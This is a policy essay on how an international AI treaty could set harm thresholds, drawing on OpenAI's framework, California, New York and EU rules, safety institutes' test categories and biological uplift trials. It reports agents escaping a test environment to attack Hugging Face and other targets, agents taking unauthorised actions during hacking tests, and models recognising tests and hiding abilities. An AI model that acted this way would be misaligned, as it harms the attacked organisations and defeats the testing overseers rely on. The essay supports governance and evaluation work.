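| Tier | Cyberattacks | CBRN weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
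| 2 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Enables a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat | Broadly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Outperforms the best experts, works alone for long periods, and may evade human control without anyone being able to tell |

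The tiers have some gaps. The higher CBRN tiers cover only biological and chemical threats, as in the Preparedness Framework. The EU code requires measurable tiers for all four named risks, but the public framework has none for manipulation, which OpenAI calls an exploratory area. The loss-of-control tiers combine skill at long tasks with skill at evading monitors, so it is unclear where a model skilled only at evading monitors would belong.

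The Preparedness Framework also sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and the newer document acknowledges that the two may define catastrophe differently. If a model helped cause an outbreak that killed 400 people, the death toll would exceed California's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

The second and third tiers for cyber and CBRN nevertheless match the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The same description of a model's abilities corresponds to 50 deaths in one document and thousands in the other, so OpenAI probably didn't derive it from either number. If a treaty copied both the figures and the tiers, its drafters would need to explain why a model at tier 2, for instance, could plausibly cause the amount of harm the treaty specifies.

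### When forty intrusions are one incident

Suppose a model breaks into forty companies and destroys data worth $35 million at each. California's law counts intangible property, so the losses total $1.4 billion. That exceeds the law's $1 billion threshold if the intrusions count as a single incident. If they count as forty incidents, each falls far below the threshold, and the law would not treat the risk as catastrophic.

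SB 53 does not define "single incident", and OpenAI repeats the phrase without explaining it. Yet OpenAI's cyber tiers describe whole campaigns. Tier 3's examples include a model that orchestrates its own campaign, and even tier 1 mentions coordinated attacks on several organisations. A tester could therefore show that a model can attack forty companies, while someone assessing severity could count the damage to only one.

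Insurers have long argued about the same problem. After the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center, they spent years in court over whether two aircraft hitting two towers were one event or two. Billions of dollars depended on the answer, and juries gave different answers for different insurers. A treaty should define in advance what counts as one event.

One option is to combine events that the same people planned. That would work for a gang with a list of forty targets, but not for a model that chose its targets without instructions, or for forty unrelated gangs that used the same published trick to get past the model's safeguards.

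Combining every harm that a model contributed to would instead be too broad. A popular model with hundreds of millions of users will contribute to many small frauds, and for almost any such model, the combined losses would eventually exceed $1 billion.

A better rule would count events as one incident if a single correction could have stopped them all. If the forty intrusions came from a single instruction, the developer could have blocked one account. If they came from a single flaw in the safeguards, it could have repaired the flaw. If they came from copies of the model working together, it could have shut down the copies. Intrusions by forty gangs that used different methods and had no contact with each other would count as forty incidents.

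The treaty would also need a time limit. If it counted only losses within 30 days of the first intrusion, and an attacker hit one company a week for forty weeks, only the first five intrusions would count, with losses of $175 million. A limit of 30 days between one intrusion and the next would work better, because all forty would then count.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that hundreds of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. Those agents worked together against one target, so the attack is easily a single incident. The complaint also alleges similar attacks, which OpenAI and others identified later, on other targets, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. If the agents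 escaped OpenAI's test environment through the same weakness each time, the attacks should probably count as one incident. But this is hard to establish because OpenAI holds most of the evidence, and the attorney general accuses it of withholding details. A treaty could presume that similar attacks by one developer's models are linked unless the developer shows otherwise.

The EU code avoids part of the problem because it sets no minimum loss for an incident. A developer may cover similar incidents in one report if they happen close together, but this only reduces paperwork. The code has no rule for adding up the losses.

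### What the laws enforce

The laws make it harder for companies to ignore their own promises. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer may change the framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

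The penalties under California's SB 53 are small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, because a developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version of SB 53 had a $10 million maximum and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped both as they narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and its own suspicions to find out whether developers comply.

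European regulators have more means of oversight. Signatories of the code must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, and may proceed only if they have judged its risks acceptable. The AI Office can enforce the Act's rules for new models from August 2026 and for older ones from August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

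All three sets of rules also require developers to report incidents:

| Rules | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

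Short reporting deadlines are little use if the law defines an incident too narrowly. A Californian emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a model can break out of a test without doing that. New York's law has the same four categories.

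The EU code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches has no minimum number of victims. It would probably have covered the attack if the code applied to OpenAI's experimental models.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The first page of the attorney general's complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

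### What the laws leave to OpenAI

SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it sets thresholds but doesn't prescribe any, so a company that wrote a weak framework and followed it would comply. The EU code is stricter. It requires the developer to use measurable tiers, leave a margin for error and justify its conclusion, though the developer still proposes what counts as acceptable.

OpenAI says it makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a tier. It treats the abilities it finds in one round of tests as a minimum, since users may find better ways to bring them out. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Both precautions are sensible, and a treaty could require them, though California and New York do not.

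OpenAI also has considerable freedom over who checks its work. It "may" consult outside experts. The EU code calls for independent evaluators unless the developer can justify going without them, but neither California's nor New York's final law requires an outside audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. None of these rules would give another country's government a say in the decision.

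### What a treaty could borrow

California's definition meets the test of setting a level of severity, but it doesn't distinguish harm by location, so sixty deaths in Los Angeles count as much as sixty in Lagos. A treaty should count only harm outside the state that approved the model toward the severity threshold. Requiring just some foreign harm would not be enough, because one foreign tourist among the victims in Los Angeles would then bring a domestic disaster within the international reviewer's mandate.

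The EU's definition covers only risks with a significant impact on the Union market, a limit that a treaty could not use. An attack that shut down mobile payments across Kenya, for example, might fall outside it. Signatories must assess cyberattacks anyway, so the limit matters most for the unnamed risks that they must identify themselves.

A fixed damage threshold also favours rich countries. Suppose a cyberattack opens a dam and the flood destroys 10,000 homes. If each home is worth $300,000, the loss is $3 billion. If each is worth $20,000, the loss is $200 million, far below California's $1 billion threshold, though just as many families have lost their homes. A treaty could set the threshold at $1 billion or 1% of the affected country's annual output, whichever is lower. For a country with an output of $10 billion, that would be $100 million. Very small states would need a minimum threshold,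 perhaps $50 million, so that a single warehouse fire didn't qualify.

The figures would need updating as well. At 3% inflation, $1 billion loses half its value in about 24 years, and treaties often last longer than that. California's technology department must recommend changes every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the state's law covers. From 2028, New York's new AI office may suggest changes to any part of that state's law. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates that could take effect immediately in exceptional cases. Of the three approaches, theirs is closest to what a treaty's list of hazards would need.

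Fifty deaths or serious injuries is probably too low a threshold for a veto. California attaches it to duties to publish and report, which burden a developer much less than losing the right to release a model. Governments would be more likely to accept an international reviewer's refusal if the harm at stake were closer to the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A treaty could use both levels. The reviewer would examine any risk of at least 50 victims abroad, and could refuse the model if the risk reached 1,000 deaths abroad.

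## What British, American and Chinese institutes test for

Even if a treaty let the reviewer refuse any model that might kill 1,000 people abroad, someone would still have to find out what each model can do. Several governments have set up safety institutes for this kind of work. Britain has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department.

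China's counterpart in international talks is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2025 that the Chinese government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, is a better source of detailed test results.

### Three lists of categories

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists five areas of testing: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and human influence.

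The American list is shorter. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Hacking has since become the most urgent of these. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework that covers models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

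The Chinese list is the longest. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas. A newer edition by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updates the tests in five of them and leaves out two: collusion between AI agents, and biology and chemistry, which count as one area.

In the table, "yes" means that the institute's published list includes the category. An institute may also test for things that aren't on its list, especially if the work is classified.

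| Category | UK institute | CAISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Biological risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Chemical risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Autonomous behaviour, including self-replication | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Strength of safeguards | Yes | No | No | No |
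| Deception and scheming | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No | No | Yes | No |
| Collusion between AI agents | No | No | Yes | No |

None of the lists includes nuclear weapons. A treaty based only on what all three share would cover hacking, biology and chemistry, but not loss of control. It would be narrower than the Paris framework of November 2026, which includes both nuclear weapons and loss of control.

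Even where two lists share a category, the tests may have little in common. The British category covers influence on people, whereas Liu and colleagues' newest persuasion tests measure how far one model can change another model's opinions. Testing on models is cheaper and avoids experimenting on volunteers, but how easily a model is persuaded may be a poor guide to how easily a voter is.

"Uncontrolled AI research" is even more misleading. Google and OpenAI worry about models that speed up the work of improving AI. In 2025, the Shanghai laboratory tested instead for models that seem to pursue their developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The 2026 edition adds agents that pick up unsafe shortcuts as they expand their own memory and tools. If a treaty listed only the words "AI research", testers in Shanghai and San Francisco could both comply while measuring different things.

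### Yellow lines and red lines

The Shanghai laboratory also tries to specify how much risk is too much. A red line marks an outcome it considers intolerable. A yellow line is an early warning, based on a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. The lines divide models into three zones:

- In the green zone, developers can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and should control who uses it.
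- In the red zone, they should suspend development, release or both until they have reduced the risk enough.

The laboratory draws the lines by considering where people will use the model, where the threat comes from, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a model that can work out why an experiment with a virus failed is less dangerous on a closed hospital system with ten vetted researchers than on a free website. This approach would suit a reviewer that could approve a model for some users and not others.

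The laboratory tested 18 models in 2025, and none crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for hacking either, but most did for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. If a treaty had required international review of any model that crossed a yellow line, most models would have been reviewed for persuasion and none for hacking. Few governments would have wanted to put persuasion ahead of hacking, least of all the American government, whose main concern is hacking.

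The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone, explaining that it can't assess this risk from a single model's abilities because the danger comes from several agents working together. A reviewer that approves models one at a time would have the same difficulty.

The 2025 zones are also out of date. The summary of the 2026 edition describes trends and safeguards without sorting the models into zones again. The laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, released version 2.0 of the underlying framework in July 2026. Concordia also runs a separate monitoring platform, which at first covered models from 15 developers and four domains: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control (*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*). In August 2026 Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold (*AI Safety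 in China*).

### How a test works, from access to report

Only the developer can supply testers with an unreleased model, and in Britain and the United States it does so voluntarily. The Shanghai laboratory's 2026 edition instead covers 13 models that were available by the end of January, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone can test released models, but the results come too late to inform the decision whether to release them.

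Voluntary access gives the developer some power over the tester, who may worry about being left out next time. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside testers who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these testers to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside testers, but that doubts remain about the science and the testers' independence. A treaty could remove much of the developer's leverage by making access a condition of approval.

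A reviewer should insist on testing a model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose an institute asks 100 questions about making a virus, and the model answers 5 of them usefully with safeguards and 80 without. The higher figure shows what the model can do, which matters if someone steals it or finds a way round the safeguards. The lower figure gives an idea of the residual risk from ordinary users, but a tester who had only the public version might conclude from it that the model had little ability in biology. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led international body, also recommends that testers distinguish a model's underlying abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards.

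Hacking is the simplest ability to score. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the tester hides a piece of text on a server, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and finds the text. A computer can mark the result without judging quality. These exercises test skills separately, so Liu and colleagues also used 32 simulated environments in which a model has to carry out an attack by itself.

Biology is harder to score. In one of the Shanghai tests, a model has to find mistakes in laboratory instructions. Others measure what it knows about dangerous substances and how often it refuses to answer. Good scores on all of these don't show whether a novice could follow the model's advice in a laboratory. For persuasion, testers can compare people's opinions before and after a conversation with the model, but any change may have faded a week later.

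A reassuring score may also be misleading because the model has recognised the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A reviewer should give less weight to a poor result on a dangerous task than to a strong one, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one.

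Testing carries its own risks. On 4 August 2026 the British institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents during controlled hacking tests, as Dong (2026) recounts in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. The agents, which ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, caused no known harm. An international reviewer that sent models to many countries for testing would have to ensure that each country could contain a model skilled at breaking out.

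The result also applies only to the version tested. Liu and colleagues found that a model can become dishonest about unrelated subjects if 1 to 5% of the material used for further training is flawed. A developer that retrained an approved model would therefore need to have it tested again, even if the changes seemed minor.

Most of the results stay private. The British institute had tested over 30 models by December 2025, but until then it had mainly shared its findings within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Secrecy keeps dangerous test questions from attackers and stops developers from training their models to pass. But an institute can share the basic facts of a test without helping anyone make a weapon. A government asked to accept a foreign institute's verdict should at least learn which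 version of the model the institute tested, with which safeguards and tools, for how long, and how confident the testers were.

### The network's joint test of AI agents

Ten institutes already work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China, the only country besides the United States that builds many frontier models, isn't a member.

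In July 2025 members of the network published their third joint exercise, a test of AI agents. Singapore led one part, on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the British institute led the other, on cybersecurity. The testers ran publicly available tasks on several models, some that anyone can download and some that only the developer holds. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents reliably, not which models were dangerous, so the exercise didn't produce a verdict that a reviewer could have used.

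It was sensible to begin with methods, because small differences in them can change a result a great deal. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a practice network each time it tries. An institute that allows 10 attempts has about a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and one that allows 50 has about a 92% chance. The first might well report that the model can't break in and the second that it can, though neither has made a mistake. Giving the model different tools, or stopping it after one hour instead of ten, could also lead them to different answers.

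The network published areas of consensus on automated tests in February 2026 and completed its first guide to best practice in July, when members met in Seoul. At that meeting, a year after the joint exercise, they were still discussing unsolved problems in testing agents. An international reviewer would need settled rules on the number of attempts and the time allowed before it could defend a refusal to a developer that got a different result.

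### Why the categories are not yet a treaty list

As they stand, the categories would fail the first test for a treaty entry, because they set no level of severity. Suppose an institute reports that a model completed 12 of the 20 steps in a simulated attack on a power company. The result belongs under "cyberattacks", but the category includes no limit for judging whether 12 steps is too many. If the treaty didn't set one, the reviewer would have to choose a limit after seeing the score, and the developer's government would accuse the reviewer of choosing it to make the model fail.

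The categories also do not distinguish harm at home from harm abroad, because an institute that tests for its own government has no reason to separate them. The international reviewer would have to make that distinction itself, although this would seldom be difficult for contagious viruses and most hacking tools.

The categories do best on outside testing, since people other than the developer already do it. But they can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a further limit in its title. A tester who has a week with a model and no information about how the developer trained it may gather little evidence despite having access.

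Priorities can also change with the government. The British and American institutes and the international network all began with "safety" in their names, and all three have dropped it. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment noted that the US administration was emphasising the opportunities of AI over its safety. A year later the same administration was restricting access to American models. A new minister can quickly redirect a national institute, which might end its tests for loss of control. If a treaty defined its scope as "the hazards that national institutes test for", that scope would change whenever the tests did.

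The Shanghai laboratory's list shows that research priorities can shift quickly too. The later edition came out only seven months after the earlier one and adds tests involving OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents, and Moltbook, a social network for such agents. Responding this fast is useful for researchers, but a treaty that adopted their list would have to keep up with the changes.

The three categories on all the lists are still the best candidates for a first version of the treaty, but each would need a named test and a score that triggers review.

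### How few states could check a result

Most governments would have to take that score on trust. The World Internet Conference's report, published in November 2026, assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of frontier AI. It grades each country on 22 indicators, from S (the highest tier) down to D, based on published evidence of laws, institutions and actions up to the end of August. In the report, an S or an A indicates "relatively stable arrangements".

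Fewer than 40% of the countries, or nine at most, reached that level for adversarial testing, evaluation of whole systems and safety audits. Around a quarter reached it for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% for sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises.

The countries did slightly better on independent verification, where more than 40% had stable arrangements. But national accreditation of the bodies that certify companies' management systems counts as evidence for this indicator. A country can check whether a company keeps proper records without having anyone who could test how well a model designs viruses.

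The report measures published arrangements, so its figures are only indirect evidence of ability. They would underrate a country that tests models in secret and might overrate one with impressive rules but no laboratory. The report also warns against applying its findings to other countries. Even so, the 24 countries it covers include the United States, China and Britain, and 13 of them are high-income. The many poorer countries it leaves out are unlikely to be better equipped.

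Under a treaty with 100 members, then, perhaps a dozen could repeat a test, and several of those would be judging their own companies.

The OPCW has a partial answer to the same problem with chemicals. It sends samples to at least two laboratories in different countries, and a laboratory has to pass regular proficiency tests to stay on its list. An AI reviewer could likewise have two institutes test each model, at least one from outside the developer's country. To check the institutes, it could give them a model with a deliberately hidden ability that looks dangerous but is harmless. An institute that failed to find the ability would lose its place on the reviewer's list until it improved.

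Members without an institute could send observers and help choose the testers. Two institutes with different loyalties would then have to cooperate to produce a false result, though these members would still not be equal to the United States or China.

### The case for starting with shared methods

Some of the people involved would postpone the argument about thresholds. The World Internet Conference recommends that institutes first exchange methods and run joint tests, then gradually explore whether to accept each other's results. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety, used the group's first meeting to suggest exploring mutual recognition of test results. CnAISDA held a closed-door discussion on testing, standards and cooperation in July 2026 (Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue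 on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026).

The case for agreeing on test methods is strong. Two governments can agree that a hacking test should allow 50 attempts without giving up any power or agreeing on which models to ban. The Shanghai laboratory has already used some British and American methods. Its 2025 tests used Inspect, free software from the British institute, and its 2026 hacking tests used CyBench, a public set of American exercises. An engineer in London could rerun much of that work without anyone's permission.

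Shared methods would also make it easier to debate thresholds later. If American and Chinese institutes got similar scores for the same model, their governments could at least argue about what the scores meant. At present, either government could dismiss the other's result as a product of the testing methods used.

But this approach works much better for hacking than for biology, where institutes are least willing to share the most informative tests. It could also become an excuse for delay. Governments might hold joint exercises for ten years without giving anyone the power to refuse a model, while developers cited the exercises as proof of oversight.

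A treaty could guard against this by setting deadlines. Each shared method could go into the technical annex as soon as the institutes agreed on it, with the score limit left blank. Member states would then have a year to agree on a limit. If they failed, a provisional limit from the technical committee would apply until they did, so a government that wanted a weaker one would have to negotiate for it.

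## Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons: what uplift studies can establish

Models' scores on biology tests have risen quickly, but it is less clear how much more people can do in a laboratory as a result. According to the AI Security Institute, models first outperformed biologists with PhDs on its open-ended questions in early 2024, and by late 2025 they scored up to 60% higher. Someone making a weapon also has to obtain materials, handle them correctly and notice mistakes. Member states need evidence of what people can do with a model's help before they can agree on a score limit for biology, and most of that evidence comes from uplift studies.

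### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers recruit people with roughly the same skills as the attacker they have in mind and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use AI models. Everyone attempts the same harmless proxy task, which requires some of the skills needed to make a weapon. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates.

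Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be more persistent or better at biology. The task has to be a proxy because asking volunteers to make a real weapon would be unethical. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees who had never done laboratory work tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein fragment.

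### What a small trial can prove

Suppose 2 of 20 people succeed at a task without a model, and 6 of 20 succeed with one. The success rate has tripled, from 10% to 30%. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely chance alone is to produce a gap at least this large. It assumes that the model made no difference, so the same eight people would have succeeded in either group. Random assignment would then put at least six of the eight in the model group about 12% of the time, and at least six in the other group another 12%. Together these give a p-value of about 0.24, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result doesn't establish that the model helped.

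The trial doesn't show that the model is safe, either. Its results are compatible with anything from a small drop in the success rate to a rise of about 43 percentage points. With 40 people in each group and the same success rates, the p-value would fall to just under 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 30%, researchers would need about 70 people in each group.

A reviewer therefore has to decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive trial. If it could refuse a model only when a trial had proved uplift, a developer could win approval by running a trial too small to detect it. But refusing every model whose uplift is uncertain would block many harmless ones.

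A better rule would require a trial large enough to show that the uplift is probably below the threshold. If the threshold were 10 percentage points, the reviewer would compare it with the top of the range, 43 points, and ask for more participants or stronger safeguards. The developer would then have a reason to pay for a large trial.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site, an American research organisation, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Seventy-seven participants could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous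 requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the model group than in the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6.

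So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is more informative in percentage points, because the counts of four and five imply a range from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not raise these novices' success rate on the core tasks by 10 points.

A treaty would have to specify whether uplift is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If an attacker's chance of success rose from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the uplift would be only 0.4 percentage points, but successful attacks would become five times as common. A threshold in percentage points would miss this increase, and although a ratio would capture it, no affordable trial could measure such low rates directly. The treaty could use percentage points for proxy tasks that a fair number of people can complete, and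 leave the effect on rare attacks to be calculated in the argument that links test results to deaths.

### Larger effects on paper and on screen

Researchers have found much more uplift when the work doesn't involve a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. Only 57 people took part, though. Ten of them did all the written questions, sometimes with a model and sometimes without, and the other 47 mostly did one programming task each.

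The AI Security Institute obtained a similar result when it asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people with a model as for the group using the internet, with a range of 2.8 to 7.9. Because this figure compares odds, the success rate itself rises by less than 4.7 times. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying by 4.7 would give the model group a success rate of about 54%.

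Developers have run smaller studies. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed only one of seven developers, Anthropic, as having reported such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and one group used a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift was notable and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection. That was a reasonable precaution, but groups that small could not give another government a reliable estimate of the uplift.

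These results are consistent with the Active Site trial, because a model can help someone write a good plan long before it can help that person carry it out. However, the institute reports that in its unpublished laboratory studies, novices have succeeded at hard tasks using a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells. Heavy users may simply be more determined, so the institute would need to publish its comparison groups before anyone could weigh its result against Active Site's.

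### Hands-on skill and materials

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, and a weapon also requires equipment and ingredients. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits the sceptics' view, because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment.

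Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They work for SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent biological catastrophes. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or weeks alone, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half the internet group grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard, but participants found it much harder to complete the whole sequence.

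A second reply is that bad advice caused some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, the notebooks showed that only 29 people in the model group had used the right materials and method, and 12 of them (41%) produced the right result. It had looked as if another 44 people failed at the hands-on work, because 56 had apparently asked for the right materials.

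That figure probably overstates what novices in general could achieve with good advice, because people who noticed a model's mistakes may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, so a reviewer shouldn't clear a new model based on the 2025 trial. The treaty could make each trial's results expire after perhaps a year, or sooner if newer models can answer questions that stopped the original participants.

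None of this tests the sceptics' point about materials. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and a stock of supplies, and split the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to arrange all of that without attracting attention. Controls on equipment and genetic material would make that harder whichever model the attacker used, but they are national and vary in strictness, so an attacker can buy from the countries where they are weakest.

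### Trained users

People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, they may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in the relevant field would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

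Randomised trials with experts are harder to arrange, because few people qualify and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new. Anthropic has relied largely on experts' judgment to decide whether its models cross its threshold for novel weapons. It decided that Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, objected that the human evaluations might have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.

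The exercise for Mythos 5.2, released in November, shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. According to Anthropic's results, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expert teams worked for 16 hours on one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth metals. No report from this or earlier exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have completed the task in the time without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days.

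The time saved is an estimate because no group did the work without the model. People often misjudge how much a model helps. In the Active Site trial, participants without models became more convinced over the weeks that one would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold but wants to know what score would have crossed it. A treaty would have to set that score before the exercise. It would also have to require a comparison group of experts, even a small one, and a separate threshold for trained users, since a model could be useless to novices and still help a virologist.

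### When a trial has to happen

Of the three weapon types, biological weapons have by far the most evidence and the clearest potential to spread harm across borders, so they are the best place for a reviewer to require uplift trials. The difficulty is that these trials can take far longer than the days or few weeks developers usually have between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR (2026) puts its cost at $1.9 million, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

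METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using faster tests for each model in between. If a trial then showed more uplift than the faster tests had suggested, the developer could strengthen its safeguards, provided it still controlled the model. A reviewer could accept this arrangement for a model that people use online, but should require a completed trial before anyone publishes a model for download, because the developer could not correct a mistake afterwards.

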